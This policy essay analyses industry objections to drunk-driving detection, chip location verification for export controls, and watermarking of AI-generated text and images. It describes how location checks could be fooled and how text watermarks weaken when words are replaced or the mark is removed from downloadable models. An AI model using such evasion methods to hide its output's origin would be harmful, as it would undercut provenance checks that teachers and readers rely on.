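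The accuracy objection has the best evidence behind it. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, warned that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips annually. The report doesn't show its calculation, and simple multiplication gives a higher number. If the technology wrongly blocked one in every thousand sober trips, it would block about 227 million a year. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that people drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. So even if the system caught every drunk driver, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

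That is about 23,000 wrongly stopped trips for each of the 10,000 lives saved. At 99.999% accuracy it would be about 230, which many people would accept. The harm also depends on what the car does. A car that prompts the driver for a second reading is much less of a nuisance than one that won't move.

NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9% accuracy. It sells no cars and expects mature detection technology to reduce road deaths dramatically, so its agreement with the carmakers is some evidence that their objection is sound. But NHTSA isn't wholly independent, because it relies partly on industry experts for its view that the technology is immature, and it has a missed deadline to explain. Its report also gives no measured error rate for any system, so readers can't tell how far short the sensors fall.

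The carmakers' own conduct does little to contradict their objection. They already sell cameras that watch drivers for drowsiness and inattention, so they can hardly call a camera in the cabin infeasible, but telling a driver just over the legal limit from one just under it is harder. Several states are testing breath sensors in official vehicles, but those sensors are not yet passive. Carmakers' private results on how often their prototypes misjudge sober drivers could settle more, and Congress could demand them. NHTSA has worked with an industry coalition on alcohol sensors since 2008, so it should have seen some of this research.

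Claims by a tool's supporters should have to pass the same tests. In a June 2026 fact sheet, MADD claimed that passive anti-drunk-driving technology "already exists today". But NHTSA reviewed the technology twice in 2024 and found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. MADD may have prototypes in mind, but a prototype doesn't show that carmakers could fit the system to every new car.

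Congress could further test the objections from carmakers and hospitality groups by amending the requirement. The amendment could delay the requirement until independent testers confirm a stated accuracy. A carmaker concerned only about accuracy should accept that. Restaurants have a fair point that an imprecise sensor will stop some people who drank legally. A rule could address this by having the car act only on readings well above the limit, though this would miss some drunk drivers. A trade group that still objected would probably be defending drink sales.

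The privacy objection is partly sound. Chip Roy, a Texas congressman, wrote that "no company or third party should invasively track our movements" (quoted in Molina, 2026, *Killswitch Engage*). MADD replies that the law doesn't authorize tracking, remote shutdown or access to driving data. That is a good answer to the "kill switch" label, which suggests that an official could turn off someone's car remotely. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the label. But a law that doesn't authorize data collection may not forbid it either, and a carmaker could keep the readings unless some other rule stopped it. A short amendment could ban storing or transmitting them.

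In June 2026 MADD offered to work with any member of Congress on privacy. The following month Representative Scott Perry was pushing a bill to repeal the requirement altogether, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). This suggests that privacy protections would not satisfy Perry, but it isn't conclusive, because MADD had not drafted any protections and they would not address the complaint about cost. Roy proposed repeal in April, before MADD's offer, so that proposal doesn't show how Roy would have responded to it.

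Some opponents object on principle. In the January 2026 House debate, which ArcaMax covered, a Pennsylvania congressman said it was wrong to punish everybody for a crime that only some people commit. No amendment would fully answer that objection. But the law's burden on sober people depends largely on how often it would stop them by mistake, which is again a question of accuracy.

Doubts about the sensors' accuracy therefore justify delaying the requirement for now, even though carmakers benefit from the delay. They are a poor reason to repeal it, since the sensors may improve and the privacy problem has an easy fix.

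### Two errors to expect

People who have correctly predicted that an industry will resist are liable to dismiss its sound objections. For example, a supporter of drunk-driver detection who treated the accuracy figures as a carmakers' excuse might push through a rule that stranded millions of sober people. Those people would have a legitimate grievance, and the tool could lose its initial public support.

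The opposite error is to treat every request for more study as neutral. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the detection rule. In June its Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a funding bill that would block the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the committee's amendment, the transportation secretary "may study" the technology instead. A committee vote doesn't change the law, but the amendment would replace a duty to regulate with permission to do research, which would satisfy a group that wanted no rule at all.

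Delay is worth money to anyone who would lose from a tool, so a group may ask for study after study without caring about the results. Tran and colleagues suspect something similar in AI policy, where firms call for "evidence-based policymaking" yet cite less evidence than most other organizations. Their data can't confirm this suspicion because it doesn't show the firms' motives.

People who seriously want more study say what question it should answer, when it will be finished, and what result would lead them to accept the tool. NHTSA's program partly meets this standard. The agency is developing a device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so that it can test every sensor the same way. But the law requires it to give Congress an anticipated timeline, and the timeline section of its February 2026 report contains no date. NHTSA also hasn't decided what accuracy it would accept. If it published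 that figure, along with the error rate of each sensor it tests, carmakers would have a target and Congress could see each year whether the remaining delay was justified.

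## Chip location verification: the dispute with Nvidia and the chip industry

Carmakers can correctly say that nobody has built a sensor accurate enough to detect drunk drivers passively. Chipmakers have a weaker technical case against location checks. The basic method relies on the speed of light. No signal can travel faster, so a chip that responds quickly to a server must be near it. The industry's better arguments concern how foreign buyers would react and how smugglers might get around the check.

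### How a delay-based check works

US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers usually get around the rules by sending chips through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a distributor or shell company in a place such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. Nobody notices the move unless an inspector visits the place where the chips are supposed to be.

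A delay-based check replaces the visit with a timed exchange of messages. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. An old reply can't be reused because the number is new each time, and no other machine can produce the signature without the chip's key. Modern GPUs, the processors that run most advanced AI models, can already prove their identity this way.

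The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 away. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through air or empty space, and about 200 km through optical fiber. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km, or within 1,000 km if the signal traveled only through fiber.

| Time for the round trip | Farthest possible distance at the full speed of light | Farthest possible distance in fiber |
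|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

A cautious inspector would use the larger distance, since a smuggler could send the signal partly by radio, which is faster than fiber. Even so, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out all of mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Verification is much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam.

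Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls, and smugglers can easily fake them.

### Accuracy and ways to cheat

Real replies take longer than the physical minimum because cables bend, network equipment briefly holds messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If a chip is 200 km from the server, the round trip through a straight fiber would take 2 milliseconds. With detours and equipment delays it might take 4, and the server could conclude only that the chip was within 600 km. In most places, the check can place a chip to within hundreds of kilometers at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring warehouses apart.

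These errors can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as its key is secret. The server can also remove most of the effect of congestion by repeating the question a hundred times and keeping only the fastest reply. If an honest owner's chip fails once, it will therefore usually pass on a later try.

Smugglers could also disconnect the chip from the internet so that it never replies. The inspector would then have to treat a missing reply as a warning, although a broken chip, or one in a military or bank data center with no outside connection, wouldn't reply either. A skilled attacker might extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the landmark server, so that the device replies while the chip is in China. Someone who took over the landmark server could falsify the times.

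The check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, using chips that pass every location test. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, listed this kind of remote access among the ways around US controls, along with smuggling and intermediaries (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Stopping such remote access requires separate rules about customers.

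### What the check would cost

According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that the location check would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The server cost might be lower, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers.

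These amounts are tiny for Nvidia, which earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter just from selling less advanced chips to China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). At that rate, half a day of those sales would pay for a year of the most expensive version of the server network. China now provides only a small part of Nvidia's revenue.

The estimates leave out the cost of following up on failed checks. If an agency checked a million chips and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, it would have a thousand cases to investigate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already has too few staff to keep up with smuggling.

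A location check could cost Nvidia anywhere from almost nothing to $4 billion a year in sales. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China secretly in three months of 2025. If that pace continued and a location check ended the trade, Nvidia could lose up to $4 billion a year, far more than it would spend on servers. The loss could be close to zero, however, because Nvidia might sell the same chips to buyers elsewhere who are waiting for them. Because the range is so wide, we can't predict from the size of the loss how hard Nvidia would fight.

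### 2025: the first bill and the industry's answer

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Foster, Bill Huizenga and other representatives from both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill required chipmakers to implement location verification within 180 days of its enactment but left the method open. It did not require a kill switch or a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a chip.

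On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." But the New York Times has reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling export-controlled H100 chips.

In July the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. They warned that the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". That month, however, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

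Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia and asked about backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, American Bazaar reported.

Nvidia replied in August with a public statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers could exploit such features and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia was answering pundits and policymakers who had suggested kill switches, and it had a strong case against that idea. But its argument didn't apply to the location verification proposed in the Chip Security Act, because a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

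The industry's clearest victory was against a different bill, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Its supporters tried to put it in the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and negotiators took it out. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. If Banks's figure is right, the campaign would have paid for itself by raising Nvidia's chance of keeping $500 million in profit by one percentage point.

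White House support probably mattered at least as much as the money. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote a book on the chip industry, told Transformer that the administration had shifted toward protecting American chip firms' market share. In December 2025, President Trump said the government would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that location verification makes sense only if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

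In the same month, Nvidia introduced optional software that lets data center customers see where their GPUs are. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described it as a way to tackle smuggling and noted Nvidia's assurance that it contained no kill switch. But Nvidia officially offered it to large cloud companies as a way to manage their equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software, which it calls Fleet Intelligence, could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

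### 2026: from "potentially infeasible" to a requirement for customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association made its "potentially infeasible" statement in March 2026, three months after its member Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence. The release does not contradict the statement, because software made for willing customers may still fail against smugglers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the bill that month. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, according to Rehman, who quotes the text. That wording answers much of the complaint about feasibility, because Commerce could not demand a technique that doesn't yet exist. The department could also choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections of the buyer's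 site instead of location signals.

That flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with but possibly much weaker. Rehman points out that the text doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips to fill the racks or move out anything incriminating. If Commerce chose announced inspections, the law might not provide the location check its supporters have in mind.

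In July 2026 members of Congress moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills into the defense bill for 2027. This gave the Chip Security Act a realistic route into law several months before Nvidia's troubles that autumn. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The US is investigating the Singapore-based company Megaspeed over whether it smuggled Nvidia GPUs into China.

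On the day Huang resigned, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives privately responding to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said he never asked them why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Their answer would have been more useful than the admission, since Nvidia had already said publicly that its GPUs could collect the necessary data.

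Opponents were still arguing against the chip measures in mid-November. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to pass the defense bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access that require companies to get a license before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

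The board reinstated Huang on November 23. A week later, the day before House members were due to question him, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into Commerce Department audits, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer and said it would apply the remote access rules worldwide. Bloomberg's reporters called the changes a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

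Nvidia had also changed how it described the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) recounts that the company promoted it in a May 2026 blog post for viewing GPU fleets, monitoring the equipment's health and checking it for tampering. By December, Huang was telling senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

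The new requirement covers only part of the problem. The shell companies that Grunewald described never intend to run a cloud business, so a rule for neoclouds may not reach them. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but the company has sold millions. Nvidia also supplies the tool for checking the chips it sells, and a similar arrangement in the tobacco industry worked badly.

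Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Huang acknowledged at the December 3 Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to let the three chip bills into the defense bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's current Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The negotiated version of the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

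The bill was not yet law on December 7, when Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package without delay (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). If it passes, Commerce will still have to choose the mechanism, and the industry will have another chance to argue for the weakest one.

### The industry's case

The objection about foreign customers' trust is stronger than the one about feasibility. A hospital or government in Indonesia has good reason to be wary of chips that report to servers under American control. The delay-based check reveals only a rough distance and does not access the data on the chip, but the customer has to trust that the software does nothing else and that a later update won't change that.

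Foster's plans make that fear more reasonable. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require an advanced GPU to have a license to operate and to prove that it had one before it could connect. A foreign buyer could fairly conclude that a system for locating chips might soon be used to stop them from running. Congress could reassure buyers by writing into the Chip Security Act that nobody may use the mechanism to disable a chip, but that reassurance would be worthless unless Congress also rejected Foster's next bill.

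The security argument is more mixed. According to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key a location check needs. The check would therefore add less to the chip than the word "backdoor" suggests. But any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and a list of where the world's most powerful computers are would be valuable to spies. Publishing the code for outside review would help with the risk of attack, and Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project. Limiting how long anyone keeps the location records would reduce the risk of spying.

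Another objection is that buyers might avoid tracking by switching to Huawei, the Chinese company whose AI chips compete with Nvidia's. Huang told senators that the United States is best served when the world runs its AI on American technology. For now Huawei is far behind in quality and volume, so a buyer who refused a location check would have to accept much worse performance. That could change, since China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. The objection will become stronger as the gap narrows, which is a reason to review any mandate every few years.

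How customers respond to verification also depends on the alternative. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia equipment in Malaysia, worries that the new license rules will slow down honest buyers. But he told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, "we're going to do it". He is only one reseller, talking about a tool he hadn't yet had to use, but his answer is what one would expect if buyers compare verification with losing access to the chips.

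Nvidia's decision to impose location checks on foreign customers suggests it doesn't expect most of them to leave for Huawei. This is some evidence against the substitution argument. But a company's own rule is easier for foreigners to accept than an American law, and Nvidia can drop its rule if customers object. Nvidia also has a business reason to prefer its own system. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as sufficient, Nvidia would have a finished product while smaller chipmakers still had to build one.

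The supporters have interests too. Companies that sell verification technology lobbied for the bill, and a mandate would give them customers. Several of the experts who call the check cheap and easy work for organizations that want tighter control of AI. They are right about the physics, but they too should have to show how often the check fails and how many smugglers it would catch.

Nvidia could provide much of that evidence now. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so Nvidia should know how often the software puts a chip in the wrong country or loses contact with it. It could also let outside testers move some chips without warning, disconnect others from the internet and try to fake replies.

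### What changed Nvidia's conduct

Better technology can't explain why Nvidia acted on November 30, because Fleet Intelligence had been available for almost a year. The Chip Security Act can't explain it by itself either, because Nvidia had not required location checks of anyone in the 18 months the bill had been before Congress, even after it became a candidate for inclusion in the defense bill in July.

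The scandal fits the dates much better. Nvidia made its announcement 18 days after Huang resigned and one day before his first appearance in Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment", with many Republicans signaling support for tighter controls. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) linked the scandal to the push for legislation and suggested that the president might have to bargain. Nvidia had beaten the GAIN AI Act a year earlier with White House help, but after November 12 it could no longer count on that help being enough.

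If so, the scandal worked mainly by making a harsh law more likely. The episode fits Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics. But to have this effect, the scandal would have needed a bill that was already written and on its way into a larger bill that Congress nearly always passes. Supporters had spent a year and a half on that work with few results.

The Commerce Department's remote access rules are a serious rival explanation. They came out in the same month and required licenses for countries where many neoclouds operate. Nvidia may have needed a way to reassure the officials who would decide on those licenses, and might have made Fleet Intelligence mandatory even if Huang had never resigned. The scandal may also have influenced the rules, in which case the two causes can't be fully separated.

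One company's behavior over three weeks can't settle the matter, but other evidence could. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, faces the same bills and Commerce rules without the scandal. If it introduces a similar requirement, the rules were probably enough. Nvidia's internal records would be better evidence. Scott announced that he would demand that the company preserve all its documents on the matter, and a plan for mandatory tracking dated before November 12 would greatly weaken the case that the scandal was decisive. If Congress drops the Chip Security Act and Nvidia then relaxes its rule for neoclouds, the threat of legislation had probably kept the rule in place.

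## Provenance watermarking: why a firm may not want to mark its output first

An AI developer may refuse to be the first to watermark its output, even if it would accept a rule that covered everyone, because users who dislike a chatbot that marks its writing can switch to another in minutes. Nvidia, by contrast, could impose location checks on foreign customers partly because they had few other places to buy comparable chips.

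### How a secret key marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often several candidates are about equally good. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which a model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark uses a secret key to make these choices in a pattern that readers can't see.

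*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) set out a simple way to do this. Before each word, the software uses the key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It raises the scores of the green words a little, so the model picks them more often but can still pick a red word that fits much better. The lists change from word to word, so the model doesn't favor the same words throughout. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

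Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the chance of a green word from 50% to 65%. Treating each word as one token, a 200-word passage would contain about 130 green words instead of 100. To judge whether the extra 30 could be luck, the detector computes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the count and what one would expect without the mark. If *G* of the *T* words are green, and green words make up a share *γ* of the vocabulary,

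*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The score here is 30 divided by the square root of 50, or about 4.2. If the detector flags only passages that score above 4, it should wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unmarked passages. The table applies that threshold to passages of different lengths.

| Passage | Expected green words, unmarked | Expected green words, marked | Average z-score if marked | Share of marked passages caught |
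|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 50 | 65 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 200 words | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | 59% |
| 400 words | 200 | 260 | 6.0 | 98% |
| 200 words, a quarter of them replaced | 100 | 122.5 | 3.2 | 19% |

The last row overstates the watermark's strength, because replacing a word also changes the green list for the next word. The table also assumes that the model always has several plausible next words. After "2 + 2 =" it has only one, and much computer code is nearly as constrained, so code carries a weaker watermark than prose.

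Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text works a little differently. The model draws several candidate words at their usual probabilities, and the key is used to score each one. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament, with the higher score winning each match. In the setting that companies report using, the key only replaces the random numbers that would otherwise have settled the choice. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them.

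*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models. The detector, set to flag 1% of unmarked text, caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56% to 59% of those twice as long. On code it did barely better than chance. OpenAI reports higher detection rates for its own method, textGrain, of about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 for writing about psychology. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The two sets of tests used different models and texts, so they can't show which method is better.

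### How signed metadata works, and how it gets lost

Pictures and other files can carry a different kind of mark, a signed note in their metadata, which is descriptive information stored alongside a file's contents. The usual format is C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that camera makers and photo editors also use.

The software that makes a picture computes a short digital fingerprint of it. It writes a note containing the fingerprint and the name of the tool, signs the note with a private cryptographic key, and puts it in the file. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the fingerprint again. If anyone has altered the picture or the note, the check fails.

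The note is much easier to lose than to fake. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and a website may discard metadata when it shrinks an uploaded photo. The picture then looks like one that never had a note, so a missing note is not evidence of where the picture came from. OpenAI warns its customers that provenance signals may not survive edits or a move between platforms. In May 2026 it also began adding a SynthID watermark to the pixels of its images, so that some trace might remain if the note was lost.

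Text copied from a chat window carries no file metadata that could record its origin, so developers that want to mark it must build the mark into the choice of words.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark but had not released it. Internal documents called the watermark "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal. It had been ready for about a year, and The Decoder (2024) wrote that releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

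When OpenAI surveyed opinion in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. Digital Trends said these users were willing to switch to a different model, and added that 69% of users expected false accusations of cheating. The users who objected were OpenAI's customers, while the supporters worldwide included teachers and readers who might never pay it anything.

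OpenAI publicly cited technical problems. It said people could defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text. It also worried that, at ChatGPT's scale, even a low error rate would wrongly flag a great deal of writing, and that the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing.

These reasons are consistent with the 99.9% figure if it describes long, unedited passages. OpenAI could have believed them all and still welcomed them because it wanted to keep its users.

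Google made the opposite choice that year and put SynthID-Text into Gemini. It compared user ratings across nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no difference. This is good evidence that readers couldn't tell the texts apart, though Google ran the comparison itself. It is weaker evidence about the fear in OpenAI's survey that users would leave, because a student has little reason to leave a chatbot over a watermark that teachers can't check.

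### Why neither firm wants to go first

An invented example illustrates the problem the survey points to. Two AI developers each earn $100 million a year while neither marks its output. If one marks alone, it loses $20 million, of which $15 million goes to its rival as users switch. If both mark, users gain nothing by switching between them, and each developer loses only $3 million from people who use chatbots less.

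| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | A earns 97, B earns 97 | A earns 80, B earns 115 |
| **A doesn't mark** | A earns 115, B earns 80 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

Firm A earns more without the watermark whatever firm B does. It earns $115 million instead of $97 million if B marks its output, and $100 million instead of $80 million if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so neither firm marks its output, even if the public would gain far more from both firms doing so than the $6 million they would lose between them.

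A law that fined unmarked output more than $20 million a year would make marking the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. The firms would also have less reason to resist the law than to resist marking alone, since a common rule would cost each of them $3 million and marking alone would cost $20 million. They would still slightly prefer no rule. But if reliable marks brought each firm an extra $5 million when both used them, each would earn $102 million, and both would want the law even though neither would mark without it.

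Freely downloadable models weaken this result. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, because it sits in the software that picks the words. Suppose such models were good enough to raise each firm's loss under the common rule from $3 million to $12 million. The firms would then have four times as much reason to oppose the rule, and the fine would have to exceed $27 million to keep them both marking. The public would also gain less, because the people with the most to hide would be the first to switch to downloadable models. A few methods make the mark harder to disable by putting it into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names GaussMark and MarkTune for text and Stable Signature for images.

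In August 2026 Anthropic came close to testing the case in the top right cell of the table when it announced that new Claude models would mark all their text everywhere, with no way for users to turn the mark off. It was complying with EU law, and said it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Thousands of people joined the online argument. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) rejected giving up any clarity or quality for the sake of hidden clues. The business press reported cancelled subscriptions. Within a week, a tool that claimed to strip the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

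Two months later OpenAI announced textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU. Elsewhere, business customers who reach its models through the API, its interface for software developers, can turn the mark on. OpenAI said the regional approach gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The approach also fits the table's prediction for a firm whose rivals must mark their output in the EU but not elsewhere.

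Anthropic nevertheless kept marking its output, and by November 8 it listed older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 as marked too (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). EU law required it to mark those models, but a company losing a fifth of its revenue would have had a strong reason to find a way to limit the mark to Europe. The loss from going first may therefore be much smaller than the survey suggested, though we can't say how small without figures for cancellations.

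### The rules in California and the EU

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and the main duties took effect in August 2026, at the same time as the EU's. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the act, worked on it with EU lawmakers, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). The act covers images, video and audio but not text, as the think tank CEPA points out. It therefore does not require the kind of mark that OpenAI had withheld. The United States has no federal marking requirement, while China requires visible labels as well as hidden ones.

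Legislators have amended the act twice. In 2025 they extended it to large online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. The second set of changes, SB 1000, became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes.

| | Before SB 1000 | After SB 1000 |
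|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Developers of any generative AI system open to the public in California |
| Free checking tool | An "AI detection tool" | A "disclosure verification tool", which another company may supply and which may limit access to prevent misuse |
| Visible label | Developers must offer users the option | No such duty |
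| Hidden mark | Required where technically feasible | Still required, and it must work with widely recognized industry standards |
| A licensee who disables the mark | The developer must revoke the license | The developer has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it |

Companies gained from several of these changes. They can buy a checking tool instead of building one, and they no longer have to offer a visible label. Large developers may also benefit from the end of the million-user threshold, because small rivals now have to bear the fixed costs of compliance. But the amended act also requires hidden marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, a standard that a signed note alone could hardly meet. None of this proves that lobbying produced the changes, because the text of a law doesn't record who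 asked for each clause.

The provisions on licensees partly address the problem of downloadable models. A developer must act if it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark, but has no duty to look for such licensees. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and removes the mark would probably escape these provisions.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-made content, including text, in a form that machines can detect, but only as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. Jones Day expected the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organizations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

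Companies helped write the rules they would follow. The Commission says independent experts prepared the code in a process open to industry and others, and OpenAI says it contributed alongside hundreds of other participants. OpenAI says it supports the code because "clear, workable rules" give companies certainty. A common rule solves part of the problem for a firm that had feared losing users if it alone marked its output.

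The code is also fairly easy to comply with, since each developer can use its own method and keys. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared way to check text from different developers and no independent body to audit the developers' claims. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay would have to check separately with every company whose model the student might have used.

Lawmakers also extended the marking deadline to December 2, 2026, in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Anthropic describes the extra time as a transition period for models launched before August 2. That period has now ended, so the duty applies to both old and new models. Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

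### Separating the commercial motive from the sound objections

OpenAI's current conduct helps in weighing its 2024 reasons for withholding the watermark. It now marks text in the EU, although people can still evade the mark by rewording the text, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still mentions "significant limitations". To limit the risk of false accusations, OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organizations use the detector. It could have done the same in 2024, which suggests that this risk was more a reason to restrict the detector than to withhold the watermark. But textGrain is a newer method, and OpenAI may have thought a watermark that almost nobody could check wasn't worth the trouble until a law required it.

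The users' complaint about quality has little support. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text changed the measured quality of prose no more than running the same model a second time did. On programming problems, one model did equally well with and without the mark, and the other solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without, a difference a programmer might reasonably care about. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Claude or Gemini because the companies have not released matching marked and unmarked answers.

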